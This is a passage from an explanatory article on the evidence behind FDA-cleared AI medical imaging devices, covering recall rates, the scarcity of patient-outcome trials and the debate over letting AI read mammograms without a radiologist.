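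About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Most AI devices are cleared because they are similar to an existing product, and this route does not require a new trial on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link was less certain after the researchers accounted for other differences.

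Clinical validation usually measures accuracy, not whether patients live longer or recover better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for devices that had been tested on outcomes such as death, stroke, disability and quality of life. Of the 1,357 cleared devices, 34 had a registered trial and only three had been tested on such outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices, and three of those had a registered trial of any kind.

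These numbers do not measure nonsensical errors either, and a device without such a trial may still be safe. The search relied on links in FDA documents and automated searches for product names, so it could have missed studies that did not use those names. A trial of patient outcomes would still be valuable because it would include the effect of absurd errors along with everything else, including unnecessary scans, lost trust, and cancers found or missed as a result.

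The FDA also has limited capacity to follow up problems such as the reported mislabelling of fetal ultrasound images. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with new AI devices after losing key staff. A US health department spokesperson said the agency was trying to expand its capacity in this area.

### The dispute over reading without a radiologist

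Most of these safeguards assume that a trained person looks at the image. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, proposed in 2026 to remove that person from many cases. Futurism, citing Radiology Business, reports that he told a panel that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. In his example, AI would read screening mammograms first, and radiologists would look only at those it flagged as abnormal. He expected "major savings".

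Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He also accused hospital administrators of being easily fooled by AI companies. Neither man's quoted remarks include figures for how many cancers such a system would find or miss.

Futurism cites the Stanford study of mirages as further evidence against the plan. That study tested general vision-language models, whereas breast-screening software usually relies on detectors. The study is a strong objection only if a hospital intends to use the newer vision-language models.

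Nonsensical false alarms are less of a problem for Katz's proposal than they might seem, because a radiologist would still see every flagged image and could reject a ridiculous mark. Under such a system, the Sheffield X-ray with the marked pacemaker would have gone to a radiologist, who might have found the cancer that the program missed. But radiologists can also miss the obvious, as the gorilla experiment showed.

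The radiologists' case is stronger for images that the AI calls normal, because nobody would look at them and no strange mark would warn anyone of a mistake. Software makes this kind of error when it calls a pelvis with Paget's disease normal, or misses a collapsed lung because there is no drain. If radiologists in Sheffield had read only the 999 X-rays that the Samsung program flagged, they would have avoided more than 80% of their reading but left unread as many as 36 X-rays from patients with lung cancer. The program was not designed to work alone, and the radiologists' own reports had missed 31 of the 92 cancers, so the example illustrates the risk but cannot be used to estimate it for breast screening.

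Removing the radiologist from flagged images as well would be harder to defend, because an absurd mark could then lead directly to a CT scan or a biopsy. Legal responsibility would not necessarily pass to the manufacturer. AuntMinnieEurope reported on a debate about chest X-rays in which a speaker named Gleeson said that the person who acts on an algorithm, not the company that developed it, will be responsible if something goes wrong.

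A narrower version of Katz's idea also has some support. Line Tveiten, a radiographer at the trust that runs Bærum Hospital, told Antonopoulos that the trust's experience with BoneView showed potential for autonomous use "in select examinations". She added that a doctor must still see patients who may have an injury other than a fracture. A hospital that tried this in breast screening could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the mammograms the AI had classified as normal. This would reduce the savings, but the hospital would learn how many cancers the AI was missing and whether any were obvious.
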